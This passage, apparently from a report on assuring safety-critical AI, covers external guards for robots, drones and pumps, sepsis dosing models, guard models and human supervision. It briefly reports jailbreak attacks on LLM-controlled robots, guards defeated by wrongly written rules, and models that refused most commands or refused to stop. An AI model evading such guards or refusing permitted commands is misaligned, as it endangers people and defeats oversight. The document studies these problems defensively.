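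York's example of an assurable control that uses AI is a clutch controller with a small neural network. If such a network had three inputs, each divided into 200 steps, a computer could test all 8 million combinations. Engineers would still have to show that the output does not jump between steps, but this is feasible for a small network. Nothing similar is possible for a language model, since even 20-word requests from a vocabulary of 1,000 words allow 10⁶⁰ different inputs.

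### Trusting the guard instead of the AI

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes the general case for this architecture. Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, so engineers of conventional systems also rely on understanding the design well enough to argue that it has few or no faults. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to rely on the AI as little as possible and trust a conventional guard instead.

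One example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain region of airspace. A conventional navigation system detects when the aircraft is about to leave that region, and a conventional guidance system then takes over. If both systems work, the aircraft stays inside the region however badly the AI flies it.

The guarantee covers only what the guard checks, so the aircraft could still crash on someone inside its permitted area. It also depends on three conditions:

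- The guard can measure the danger early enough to act, without relying on the AI.
- There is a safe state, and the guard can bring the system to it.
- The guard has the last word over what the machine does.

Measuring the danger is especially hard on public roads, because cars usually need AI to interpret what their sensors detect. If the guard relies on the same interpretation, and that interpretation misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Uber test car that killed a woman walking with a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, so it never correctly predicted her path.

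A simple radar brake does not need to identify objects, but it deals with only some kinds of accident, and braking hard is not always the right response. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the application where possible. For instance, a driverless shuttle bus with its own track does not need AI to monitor other traffic.

The guard must also keep working when the AI fails. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists resources the guard and the AI might share, including sensors, power, processors and communications. Nesti and colleagues ran both on one chip but in isolated parts, so that a crash or cyberattack on the AI's side would not spread to the guard.

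To override the model, the guard must act on the motors directly, because the model could fail to act on a warning. The model must also be unable to change the guard's settings, or it could raise the limits.

Like any added safeguard, a guard can create hazards of its own, as Bloomfield and Rushby accept. The architecture also depends heavily on the guard's rules being correct, since even a perfectly reliable guard will enforce a mistaken rule.

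### RoboGuard: when a model writes the rules

Engineers can write the rules for a syringe pump in advance. A robot that moves through unfamiliar buildings needs rules about objects it has not yet seen. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, uses a language model to write them, in two stages:

1. The designers supply general rules, such as not harming anyone. A separate language model applies them to the robot's current map and writes specific rules in a formal logic, such as never driving to the spot where a person is standing. This model does not see the user's request, so a user cannot manipulate it directly.
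2. A conventional algorithm compares the robot's plan with these rules. It lets the plan through if it complies and otherwise replaces it with one that does.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always produces a plan that follows the specific rules, whatever the robot's own language model proposed. The plan's safety then depends on whether the rules are right.

RoboGuard was tested in three kinds of simulated surroundings with 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. An automated jailbreaking method made the unprotected robot accept 92.3% of them. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see its inner workings, and the robot still completed all of its safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 attacks, which had all succeeded without it.

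Even if the 35 attacks had been independent, the true success rate could still be about 8%. They were rewordings of only seven requests, so they provide less evidence than independent attacks would. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one demonstration, it had no rule about people until the robot's sensors detected a person, so it would not have protected anyone missing from the map.

An independent test of RoboGuard found similar success rates for attacks, and every successful attack resulted from a wrong or incomplete rule. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) found that 5.7% of 70 purely harmful requests got past RoboGuard, as did 9.3% of 97 longer requests, most of which mixed harmless and harmful steps. One request asked the robot to put an oven glove on the counter and leave the oven running with its door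 open. RoboGuard's language model wrote a rule against switching the oven off, and the algorithm enforced it.

RoboGuard handled only 16.5% of the longer requests correctly. Correct handling usually meant completing the harmless steps and leaving out the harmful one. Taheri and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and they used GPT-4o, which is now old; newer models would probably write better rules. But the oven error shows that a proof about the second stage does not apply to the whole guard. A team that can write its own rules should do so and have other people check them.

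Other results from physical robots are mostly demonstrations. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a humanoid robot turned typed commands into movements. When someone asked for a double backflip, a safety gate blocked the movement and the robot stood still until the next command. In a single trial in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), researchers unplugged the camera that the same type of robot used to detect people, and the robot would not move. These tests show that such fallbacks can work on real machines, but not how often they fail.

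### Harm that appears too late

The stall monitor works because the angle of attack rises before the drone falls. Other harms have no such early sign. If a pump wrongly delivers 2 mg of a drug a minute, the drug might take ten minutes to slow the patient's breathing. By the time a breathing monitor detects the problem, the patient has received 20 mg, and stopping the pump will not remove the drug from the body. In sepsis treatment, the effects of a wrong dose may take hours to appear.

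The guard then has to limit the action instead of waiting for its effect. For the pump, software could cap the total dose over any ten minutes at an amount the patient can tolerate. Someone has to know that amount beforehand, and it may differ between a healthy adult and a frail one.

A guard sometimes has to check further ahead than the next command. A drone can make a series of movements that are each safe but leave it without enough battery to return to base. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this problem for cars. Before the car carries out a high-level command, the framework checks whether the car could still reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget.

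Text is the hardest case to monitor because an error such as a wrong allergy in a medical note leaves nothing physical to measure. Software can compare the note with the patient's old record or search a message for trigger words, but it can only catch what someone has already recorded or listed. If the patient mentions a new allergy and the scribe leaves it out, these checks won't detect the omission.

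### When stopping is dangerous

The fallback for a factory robot arm can be to stop. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard, and a pump could kill a patient if it stops delivering a drug that keeps up their blood pressure.

In these cases the fallback has to keep a reduced version of the task going. Nesti and colleagues tested their architecture on an upside-down pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps balancing it. Their fallback was a conventional controller that balanced the rod without AI. It could recover the rod only from a limited range of positions and speeds, so the monitor had to switch to it before the rod left that range.

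A pump could similarly continue at the last rate a nurse confirmed and sound an alarm. That rate might be safe for a few minutes but not for hours, so this fallback only gives staff time to respond. The hospital must therefore make sure someone can reach the patient in time.

One fallback may not suit every situation. Jäger and colleagues' robot can switch between several safe controllers as conditions change, so the AI can keep control in more situations. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest separate guards for different kinds of driving. In slow traffic, radar and emergency braking may be enough, while on a motorway the guard should monitor the road further ahead and adjust the speed earlier. If no fallback can keep people safe, a guard cannot make the application acceptable, and the team should not give the model control of that task.

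### Guards that trip too often

A guard can prevent every accident by blocking everything. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, one language model broke no safety rules in simulation, but only because it refused 62% of the commands. People would soon stop using a robot that refused so often.

Even a low rate of false alarms can become a nuisance when real danger is rare. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and a guard stops every dangerous command but also one safe command in 100. Staff will see about 100 false alarms for every real one and may start switching the guard off. If the guard is off a fifth of the time, and dangerous commands are just as common then, one dangerous command in five will get through, which is too many even for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level.

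More accurate measurements reduce false alarms without making the monitor less strict. If the drone's sensor could be wrong by 3° instead of 1.5°, the monitor would have to take over at 10° instead of 11.5°. A drone that normally climbs at 10.5° would then trip the monitor on every climb.

Designers can also add a gentler control that acts earlier. Nuclear plants have a limitation system, which keeps the running plant within safe limits so that the emergency shutdown is rarely needed. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the idea to a car whose AI detects a cardboard box ahead and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake cannot identify the object and would stop the car abruptly. A separate safety system that also treats the box as an unknown obstacle could change lanes well before that. This system may use AI because the emergency brake remains as a backup.

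Small corrections can be less disruptive than a full takeover. In SAIF Autonomy's *Safe Experimentation With LLM Controlled UAVs* (2025), a drone commanded by a language model flew along a narrow air corridor while a safety module made many slight changes to its path. But the model has to cope with these changes, so SAIF Autonomy requires that it be able to handle a denied command, for example by choosing another route. *VLPSA* (2026) reports simulated robots that kept trying to pick up objects their safety filter blocked them from touching. On one set of tasks, the filter lowered the overall success rate but nearly doubled the rate of collision-free success.

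Some people will still want to switch the guard off. Designers can limit the damage by letting the model's commands reach the motors only through the guard, so that switching it off also disconnects the model and returns the machine to manual control.

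## Controls inside the model and checks by other models

A guard outside the model works only if a sign of danger appears while there is still time to act. Treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, often provides no such sign. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree on the best doses. A dose that is wrong for one patient may be right for the next, so software can't identify a wrong dose by checking the order. If the patient gets worse hours later, the cause could be the dose or the disease. Engineers who want fewer wrong recommendations therefore have to change the model itself.

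### A sepsis model that changed doses too abruptly

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, made such a change to a published model. The model was a neural network (not a language model) trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. It learned from US hospital records, and at each step it chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor. The main reward was +15 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −15 if not.

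Doctors raise and lower vasopressors gradually, because the most common one, norepinephrine, acts within minutes. A sudden drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. The model's largest possible dose change was between no drug and its top level, 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). Doctors usually consider anything above 0.5 µg/kg/min a high dose.

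The researchers retrained the published model and counted how many of 2,160 test patients would have had at least one such jump. They then made two changes:

1. They gave the model an extra input, the change in dose since the previous step.
2. They added a penalty to the cost function, the formula that training tries to make as small as possible. The penalty was proportional to max(|*V*| − 0.75, 0), where *V* is the recommended dose minus the previous one. It is zero for any change up to 0.75 µg/kg/min.

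| Who chose the doses | Patients with a maximum jump | Estimated value of the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 7.16 |
| Published model, retrained | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Model with both changes | 170 (7.9%) | 8.07 |

The changes removed more than three quarters of the jumps, but the model still made them in three times as many patients as the clinicians did. Jia and colleagues made both changes at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The extra input may account for most of the reduction, because the penalty, as the formula is written, depends on which dose the network scores highest. That choice changes abruptly, so the usual training methods can learn little from the penalty.

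The 0.75 threshold also misses a jump almost as large as the maximum. Going from the model's second-lowest level, 0.04 µg/kg/min, to its highest is a jump of 0.746, so it incurred no penalty and was not counted.

The safer model lost about three quarters of its estimated advantage over the clinicians, though part of this loss may not be real. The researchers could not ethically try the models on patients, so they estimated the values from old records, which contain few examples of what happens after a sudden jump.

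A simple limit outside the model could have blocked all of these jumps, and a hospital should add one, but it would not make the treatment right. If the model recommends 0.786 and the limit allows 0.1, the patient receives a dose that neither the model nor a doctor recommended. A strict limit would also block the rare large changes that clinicians make on purpose. Training the model to plan gradual changes addresses the part of the problem that the limit does not solve.

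*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up paper, traced the change in design back to a hazard analysis. A team of two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers applied guidewords to the steps of treatment and found 19 possible causes of a sudden dose change. Five concerned the model's development: its input features, reward, cost function, training settings and training data. Each of these led to a requirement, such as that the cost function must penalise hazardous behaviour. Most of the other causes, such as a kinked line or a nurse's miscalculation, would remain even if the model were perfect.

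The top requirement was that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice". It had no numerical limit, so it is unclear whether sudden changes in 8% of patients, compared with 3% under clinicians, meet it. A team should set the limit before it sees the results.

### What later sepsis research added

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, widened the approach from one hazard to four, including leaving very low blood pressure untreated. They retrained a related model, the AI Clinician, with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original model recommended 20,079, and the retrained model recommended 18,929, about 6% fewer than the original.

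These counts come from the training data, so they are weak evidence about new patients. The definition of "unsafe" is also doubtful. By the study's definition, clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated in 54% of cases. Festor and colleagues suggest that some did so deliberately in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

A penalty can also lead a model to avoid one hazard by creating another. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) reports that another published method changed the vasopressor dose by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min in 21% of its recommendations, compared with 2.45% for physicians. A hand-written penalty reduced the method's share to zero, but only because the model stopped recommending the drug.

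Fang and colleagues then used software to infer the limits from physicians' past decisions. This also eliminated the sudden changes, and the model's doses went no higher than 0.11. They describe the result as not overly conservative, but that is hard to accept because physicians gave more than 0.75 in 2.27% of cases, and the model would have given those patients less than a sixth of that. Evaluations of models that are penalised for overtreatment also need to measure undertreatment.

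Researchers must also decide where to set limits on the patient's condition. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) sets a minimum oxygen saturation of 92%. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a breach only at 88% or below. A model that let a patient's saturation fall to 90% would breach the first limit but not the second.

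Other researchers have restricted what the model can recommend. *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes one design in which the model recommends raising or lowering the current dose by a set step, for example 0.05 or 0.1 µg/kg/min. The model cannot recommend a large jump, so no penalty for large jumps is needed. However, going from 0.05 to the maximum of 0.5 µg/kg/min takes at least five steps, which may be too slow for a patient who suddenly collapses.

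Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, narrowed the task to deciding whether to start a second vasopressor. In records from 14,453 patients, the adjusted odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the model's advice. But the model would have started the drug in 87% of patients in the external data, whereas clinicians started it in 31%. The study was not a trial, and doctors may have had reasons for withholding the drug that the records do not show. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, likewise describes most evidence on AI for fluid treatment as retrospective.

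### What a builder can change in a general-purpose model

The sepsis researchers could alter their models' inputs, rewards and training because they had the code and the data. A company that builds an application on someone else's language model usually has four weaker means of control:

| Control | What the builder supplies | Failure modes it can reduce | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
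| Restricted output | A fixed list of commands or a form to fill in | Invented commands, unreadable output | The wrong choice from the list |
| System instructions | Written rules that precede every request | Answers outside the task, wrong units or format | The model ignores or misreads a rule |
| Fine-tuning | Examples of good answers for further training | Repeated errors, needless refusals, misread jargon | Rare cases, and new errors elsewhere |
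| Retrieval | Approved documents | Invented or outdated facts | A missing passage, or a wrong reading of the right one |

**Restricted output** is the closest equivalent of the stepwise doses. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software can set the probability to zero for every piece that would break the required format, so the model can only produce valid output. Asking the model to follow the format is a weaker control. In the Talk2Drive test, an enforced list of scripts would have made it impossible for GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse to stop.

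Enforcement also carries a risk, because a model that must choose a command will choose one even without a usable request. In one of the car park runs by Feakins and colleagues, the speaker said "I want to leave easily after the event", and the speech software transcribed it as a sentence in Welsh. GPT-5.2 still chose the exit script, as the keyword rules did, but a bad guess would also have passed as a valid command. The list therefore needs an entry for "request unclear", and the designers have to decide what the car does when the model selects it.

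**System instructions** are the easiest control to apply, and a builder can change them in minutes. They can prevent many routine errors, such as giving a dose in the wrong unit. But the model has to interpret and follow them, so they tend to fail when the model does. In the X-ray laboratory's test, for example, models sometimes broke the safety rules in their own prompts. Feakins and colleagues note that instructions have had some success in other settings but remain unproven in a safety-critical setting until someone tests them there.

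**Fine-tuning** continues the model's training on examples from the application, which changes its numerical weights. It suits errors that follow a pattern. For example, if a model keeps refusing commands to stop, a few hundred examples of obeyed commands might correct it. Feakins and colleagues conclude from the errors in their test that a car maker would have to fine-tune these models thoroughly to use them safely, but they did not test whether fine-tuning would work. The sepsis results are a reason for caution, because researchers with full control of the training reduced the targeted failure but did not eliminate it.

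The side effects of fine-tuning are harder to predict than its intended effect. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Qi and others that fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data could weaken a model's safety training. A team that teaches a model not to refuse stop commands should therefore also check that it still refuses to drive onto a pavement. After every round of fine-tuning, the team has to repeat its tests for all the hazards, not only the one it was trying to fix.

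Much of this depends on the supplier. With a closed model, the builder can write instructions and add documents, but can enforce a format or fine-tune only if the supplier offers the service. Even then, the builder cannot add an input or a penalty, as the sepsis researchers did, or inspect what the training changed. The car industry's guidance on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, suggests shaping the model's behaviour through its reward. Feakins and colleagues point out that this is expensive and that generally only the model's developer can do it. For a car maker, they give more weight to choosing the right model and monitoring it in use. Builders have more freedom with a model whose weights are published, but they will still find it hard to change one behaviour without affecting others.

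### Why retrieval is only a partial control

In retrieval, software divides approved documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages instead of from what it learned in training. A hospital can update the documents without changing the model, and staff can see where an answer came from.

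Suppose a guideline gives a maximum daily dose for adults and, three paragraphs later, a lower maximum for patients who weigh less than 50 kg. A nurse asks about a patient who weighs 45 kg. The answer could be wrong in several ways:

- The hospital has not replaced an old version of the guideline.
- The search returns the general rule but not the exception.
- The search returns both, and the model uses the general rule.
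- The model uses the exception but makes a mistake in the calculation.

In each case the nurse may see a reference to an approved document, which makes the error more convincing than it would be with no source. Checking that the reference exists would not catch the error.

AI scribes and summarisers show that models misuse the right material even when it is given to them. The scribe in the pilot at the University of California, Davis, invented and omitted details although it had access to the whole consultation. Some of those errors may have started in the transcription, but transcription cannot explain the omissions in the OmitEHR study, where 24 of 25 hospital summaries left out something that both clinicians considered meaningful.

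A retrieval system answering a question about one dose should misread its documents less often than a system summarizing a whole hospital stay, because the task is easier. But its search can also miss passages the model needs. If the search returns every needed passage in 95% of cases, and the model answers correctly in 95% of those, about one answer in ten lacks a sound basis or is wrong. The team should measure the two steps separately because they need different remedies. Longer passages or a better search would help when information is missing, but not when the model misreads a complete guideline.

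### Guard models

The builder gives a guard model another model's input or output, a description of what to look for and, ideally, the source material. The guard returns a verdict or a score, and software blocks or flags anything that scores above a threshold. Builders can add a guard to a closed model without the supplier's help, which is part of its appeal.

A guard can miss an error or raise a false alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. In the Davis pilot, 5.3% of notes had an error that could do serious harm, or 53 in every 1,000. The table shows what two settings of an imaginary guard would do with 1,000 such notes:

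| Setting | Serious errors caught | Serious errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors, flags 10% of the other notes | 42 | 11 | 95 |
| Catches 95% of errors, flags 40% of the other notes | 50 | 3 | 379 |

Fewer than one flag in three marks a serious error at the first setting, and fewer than one in eight does at the second. The second setting also requires doctors to recheck more than 400 notes. If doctors stop reading the flags carefully, this stricter setting may protect patients less than the first.

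The miss rate is also the guard's probability of failure on demand. A guard that misses 20% of dangerous errors falls short of even SIL 1, which allows at most 10%. By the 3/*n* rule, a guard would need to catch about 30 independent test errors without a miss before a team could claim that it meets that limit. Errors that testers plant may be easier to spot than those a model makes naturally, so the test should include both.

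Results from 2026 suggest that guard models are weak at catching ordinary professional errors. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to recognise categories of harmful content, which helps explain why it flagged none of the factory commands whose safety depended on the state of the machine. Neither those commands nor a medical note with the wrong dose would contain anything offensive or violent.

A guard that receives the source material and the right instructions can do better, but not reliably. In the OmitEHR study, a general language model's suggestions helped both clinicians find a meaningful omission in only half as many summaries as the specialised tool's did. But the specialised tool also raised many false alarms. Neither clinician accepted 109 of its 250 suggestions, partly because each tool had to suggest ten omissions per summary even if there were fewer to find.

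A guard's measured accuracy depends on who decides what counts as an error, as the clinicians' differing labels for the CARE software showed. It also depends on the guard's instructions, which strongly affected how many errors the AI reviewers found in scribes' notes. A supplier's claim that a guard is "95% accurate" therefore means little without the definition of an error, the share of test cases that contained errors, and the separate rates of misses and false alarms.

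Some guards check whether a case resembles the training data, rather than whether the model's answer is correct. The sepsis system in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* has a component that stops the model from recommending treatments unlike those in its training data, however good their predicted outcomes. This addresses the risk that the model will choose treatments whose benefits it overestimates because it has little data on them. The component cannot detect when a common treatment is wrong for a particular patient, and it could block an unusual treatment that an atypical patient needs.

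A guard model can also share the blind spots of the language model it checks. If it does, it will miss more of that model's errors than the team would expect from its average score. Where a builder can write an exact rule, such as a maximum dose, ordinary software is the better check. A guard model is most useful for free text that no rule covers, as long as the team claims only the risk reduction it has measured on that text.

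### AMLAS: assuring a component from its data onwards

Researchers at York published a method in 2021 for showing that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its place in a particular system. They called it Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, or AMLAS. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, take a similar view of autonomous systems in general: existing safety processes still apply but need additional methods for the parts that learn. Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which can illustrate its six stages:

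1. Define the scope. The team describes the system, its hazards and the model's role. The AI Clinician suggests doses, and one hazard is that a patient with very low blood pressure receives no effective treatment.
2. Set safety requirements for the model. For example, it must not recommend both no vasopressor and almost no fluid for such a patient.
3. Manage the data. The team justifies its choice of data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for those requirements. A model for adults needs records of adults with sepsis, including some with very low blood pressure.
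4. Train the model, and record the reasons for choices such as the size of a penalty.
5. Verify the model against the requirements, using data that played no part in training.
6. Deploy the model in the wider system. The team checks that real inputs match its assumptions, for instance that the hospital records doses in the same units, and watches for errors in use.

If the model fails a requirement, the team returns to an earlier stage. The method's strength is that it links a hazard at the bedside to a decision about data or training. For example, the team can trace the 30-point penalty in the AI Clinician's reward to the hazard it is meant to reduce.

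That connection is missing for a general-purpose model. The builder of an application can still define the scope and write the requirements, but the supplier chose the training data and trained the model before the application existed, mostly to predict the next piece of text in material from the web. Feakins and colleagues regard this as a fundamental change for industries used to tracing a model's development from data collection to testing. Nobody selected the data to include enough patients with very low blood pressure, and the builder cannot find out whether it does.

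Verification then has to make up for the two missing stages. The builder can test the finished model, but tests alone can't establish very low failure rates. Fine-tuning restores part of the method, since the builder can justify the added examples and record how the training went, but this doesn't cover everything the model learned before.

A builder can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the safety-critical part of the task to a separate, purpose-built model. A hospital could let a language model draft the consultation note and train a small model only to detect when a patient mentions an allergy. All six stages would apply to the small model. The hospital could choose recordings with different accents and drug names, set a maximum miss rate and test against it. The language model could still leave the allergy out of its draft, but software could compare the draft with the small model's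 output and hold the note until someone resolves any difference.

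## Human supervision as a control

When software holds a clinical note because two models disagree about an allergy, a person has to decide which model is right. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes human oversight as a central safeguard when only part of a job is automated. But having a person sign every note doesn't protect anyone if that person has no way to tell whether a note is sound.

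### When a person counts as a control

A supervisor can stop an error only if five conditions hold together. For a pharmacist who checks prescriptions drafted by a model, they are:

- **Time to act.** The pharmacist has to finish the check before the patient takes the drug. Someone with 100 prescriptions to approve in an hour has 36 seconds for each.
- **Information independent of the AI's answer.** If the pharmacist sees only the model's summary of the patient, they cannot find an allergy that the summary leaves out.
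- **Competence.** The pharmacist must be able to judge the dose without the model's help.
- **Authority.** The pharmacist must be free to reject a prescription without being punished for the delay. Habli and colleagues note that in some workplaces people do not feel safe disagreeing with an AI.
- **A workable alternative.** A rejection helps only if someone can write a better prescription. At night, with no doctor on call, the choice may be between a doubtful drug and no drug.

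If each condition held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%.

The information condition is easy to overlook. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether an AI that renews prescriptions should need access to the patient's electronic record. Without that record, a physician who reviews a renewal may know only what the patient told the AI. If the patient forgot to mention another drug, the AI and the physician would both miss it.

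### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

Supervision can take place before, during or after the model's action, and the timing determines which harm it can prevent.

| Form of supervision | What the person does | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Accepts or rejects an output before it takes effect | Harm from any error the person notices | Actions the model should have proposed but did not |
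| Monitoring with power to intervene | Watches the system run, and stops it or takes over | Harm that develops more slowly than the person reacts | Sudden harm, and harm with no visible sign |
| Reviewing afterwards | Examines some or all outputs once they have taken effect | Repeats of the same error, and harm that is slow to develop | Harm that has already happened |

Safety engineers at the University of York describe a similar scale, on which human control becomes less direct as people move from operating a machine, to intervening when needed, to relying on an automatic off switch.

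Human approval covers only what reaches the person, so it is not necessarily the strictest form of supervision. For example, a model might read blood tests and propose which patients a doctor should call urgently. If the doctor reviews only the proposed calls, nobody checks the results the model did not flag, including any dangerous ones.

Review after the fact mostly detects harm, though it can prevent some harm that develops slowly. A physician who reads yesterday's prescriptions can still stop a cream that damages the skin after weeks of use. The same review would come too late to prevent an overdose that an infusion pump delivered in ten minutes.

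### Breast screening, where supervision works

The best evidence for human supervision comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, according to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one.

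| Result | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate a rate up to 1.2 times as high, so the trial showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse, but not that it reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI support also detected a larger share of cancers and took much less work. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports a 44% cut in screen reading, though its headline misstates the interval cancer result.

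The radiologists in MASAI were in a good position to supervise the AI. They could read the mammogram without its help and, if in doubt, call the woman back for more tests. The AI also directed their effort to the images most likely to show cancer.

However, the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists contributed to the result. It also does not show how often they overruled the AI when it was wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier laboratory study, tested this by giving 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to under 50%.

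The two studies are compatible. If an AI is usually right, a team that relies on it will do well on average, but the radiologists will offer much weaker protection when the AI is wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's answer more weight than the evidence justifies. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag.

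Several things lead people to accept a system's wrong answers. When they see the system's answer first, they look for evidence that fits it. Disagreeing also takes more effort than clicking to agree, because it requires an explanation. Each correct answer then makes the next check seem less necessary. A language model may strengthen these effects because it can produce an argument for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one.

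Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

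The age of the model matters less than usual because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. However, the trial was small, and the doctors worked on written cases rather than examining patients. It had no group working without AI, so it does not show that doctors would do better on their own.

Deferring to a good model can be sensible. Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases and a doctor working alone is right in 85%. A doctor who always follows the model will be right in 95% of cases, which is better for patients. But this doctor catches none of the model's errors, so the hospital cannot count the doctor as a control. The combined accuracy of doctor and model is not enough to distinguish a good supervisor from someone who agrees with everything. Researchers also have to report what happened in the cases where the model was wrong.

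### Rare errors and fading skills

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30%. Someone who has found nothing in the last 80 images gives up sooner on the next one and needs stronger evidence before reporting anything.

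A person supervising an accurate model rarely sees an error. If one in 500 of the model's draft prescriptions has a dangerous error, a pharmacist who checks 100 a day will come across one about once a week, among hundreds that are fine. Improving the model makes such errors rarer and probably harder to notice.

Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. A hospital could similarly plant wrong doses among those a pharmacist checks, provided that software removes any the pharmacist misses before they reach a patient. The planted errors would help keep the pharmacist alert and let the hospital measure how many errors the pharmacist catches.

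The pharmacist's competence may fade too. People keep a skill by practising it and learning from the results, and an AI that handles the routine cases takes away most of the practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI to point out growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

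The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. The 19 doctors were also very experienced, and nobody knows whether trainees would lose more skill or never acquire it. Still, the result is a reason to test supervisors regularly and to have them do some of the work without AI.

### The liability sink

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who absorbs the legal blame for a system's errors without having had real control over them, much as a heat sink draws heat away from the part that produces it. A doctor who has the final say on an AI's recommendation can end up in this position. If the doctor follows a wrong recommendation, the decision is still the doctor's, even if they had no way of seeing how the model reached it.

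The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona is a partial example. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver could have watched the road, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had chosen to put one person in the car instead of two, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while the computer drove. People are also bad at watching for hours for something that almost never happens.

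Liability gives supervisors a reason to check carefully, but only where they can act on it. A supervisor cannot create more time or obtain records that the software does not show. Employers and suppliers decide most of the five conditions, and they have less reason to fix a failed condition if the supervisor takes the blame for it. The supervisor may respond by redoing all of the model's work, which removes the benefit of using it, or by signing off without checking properly.

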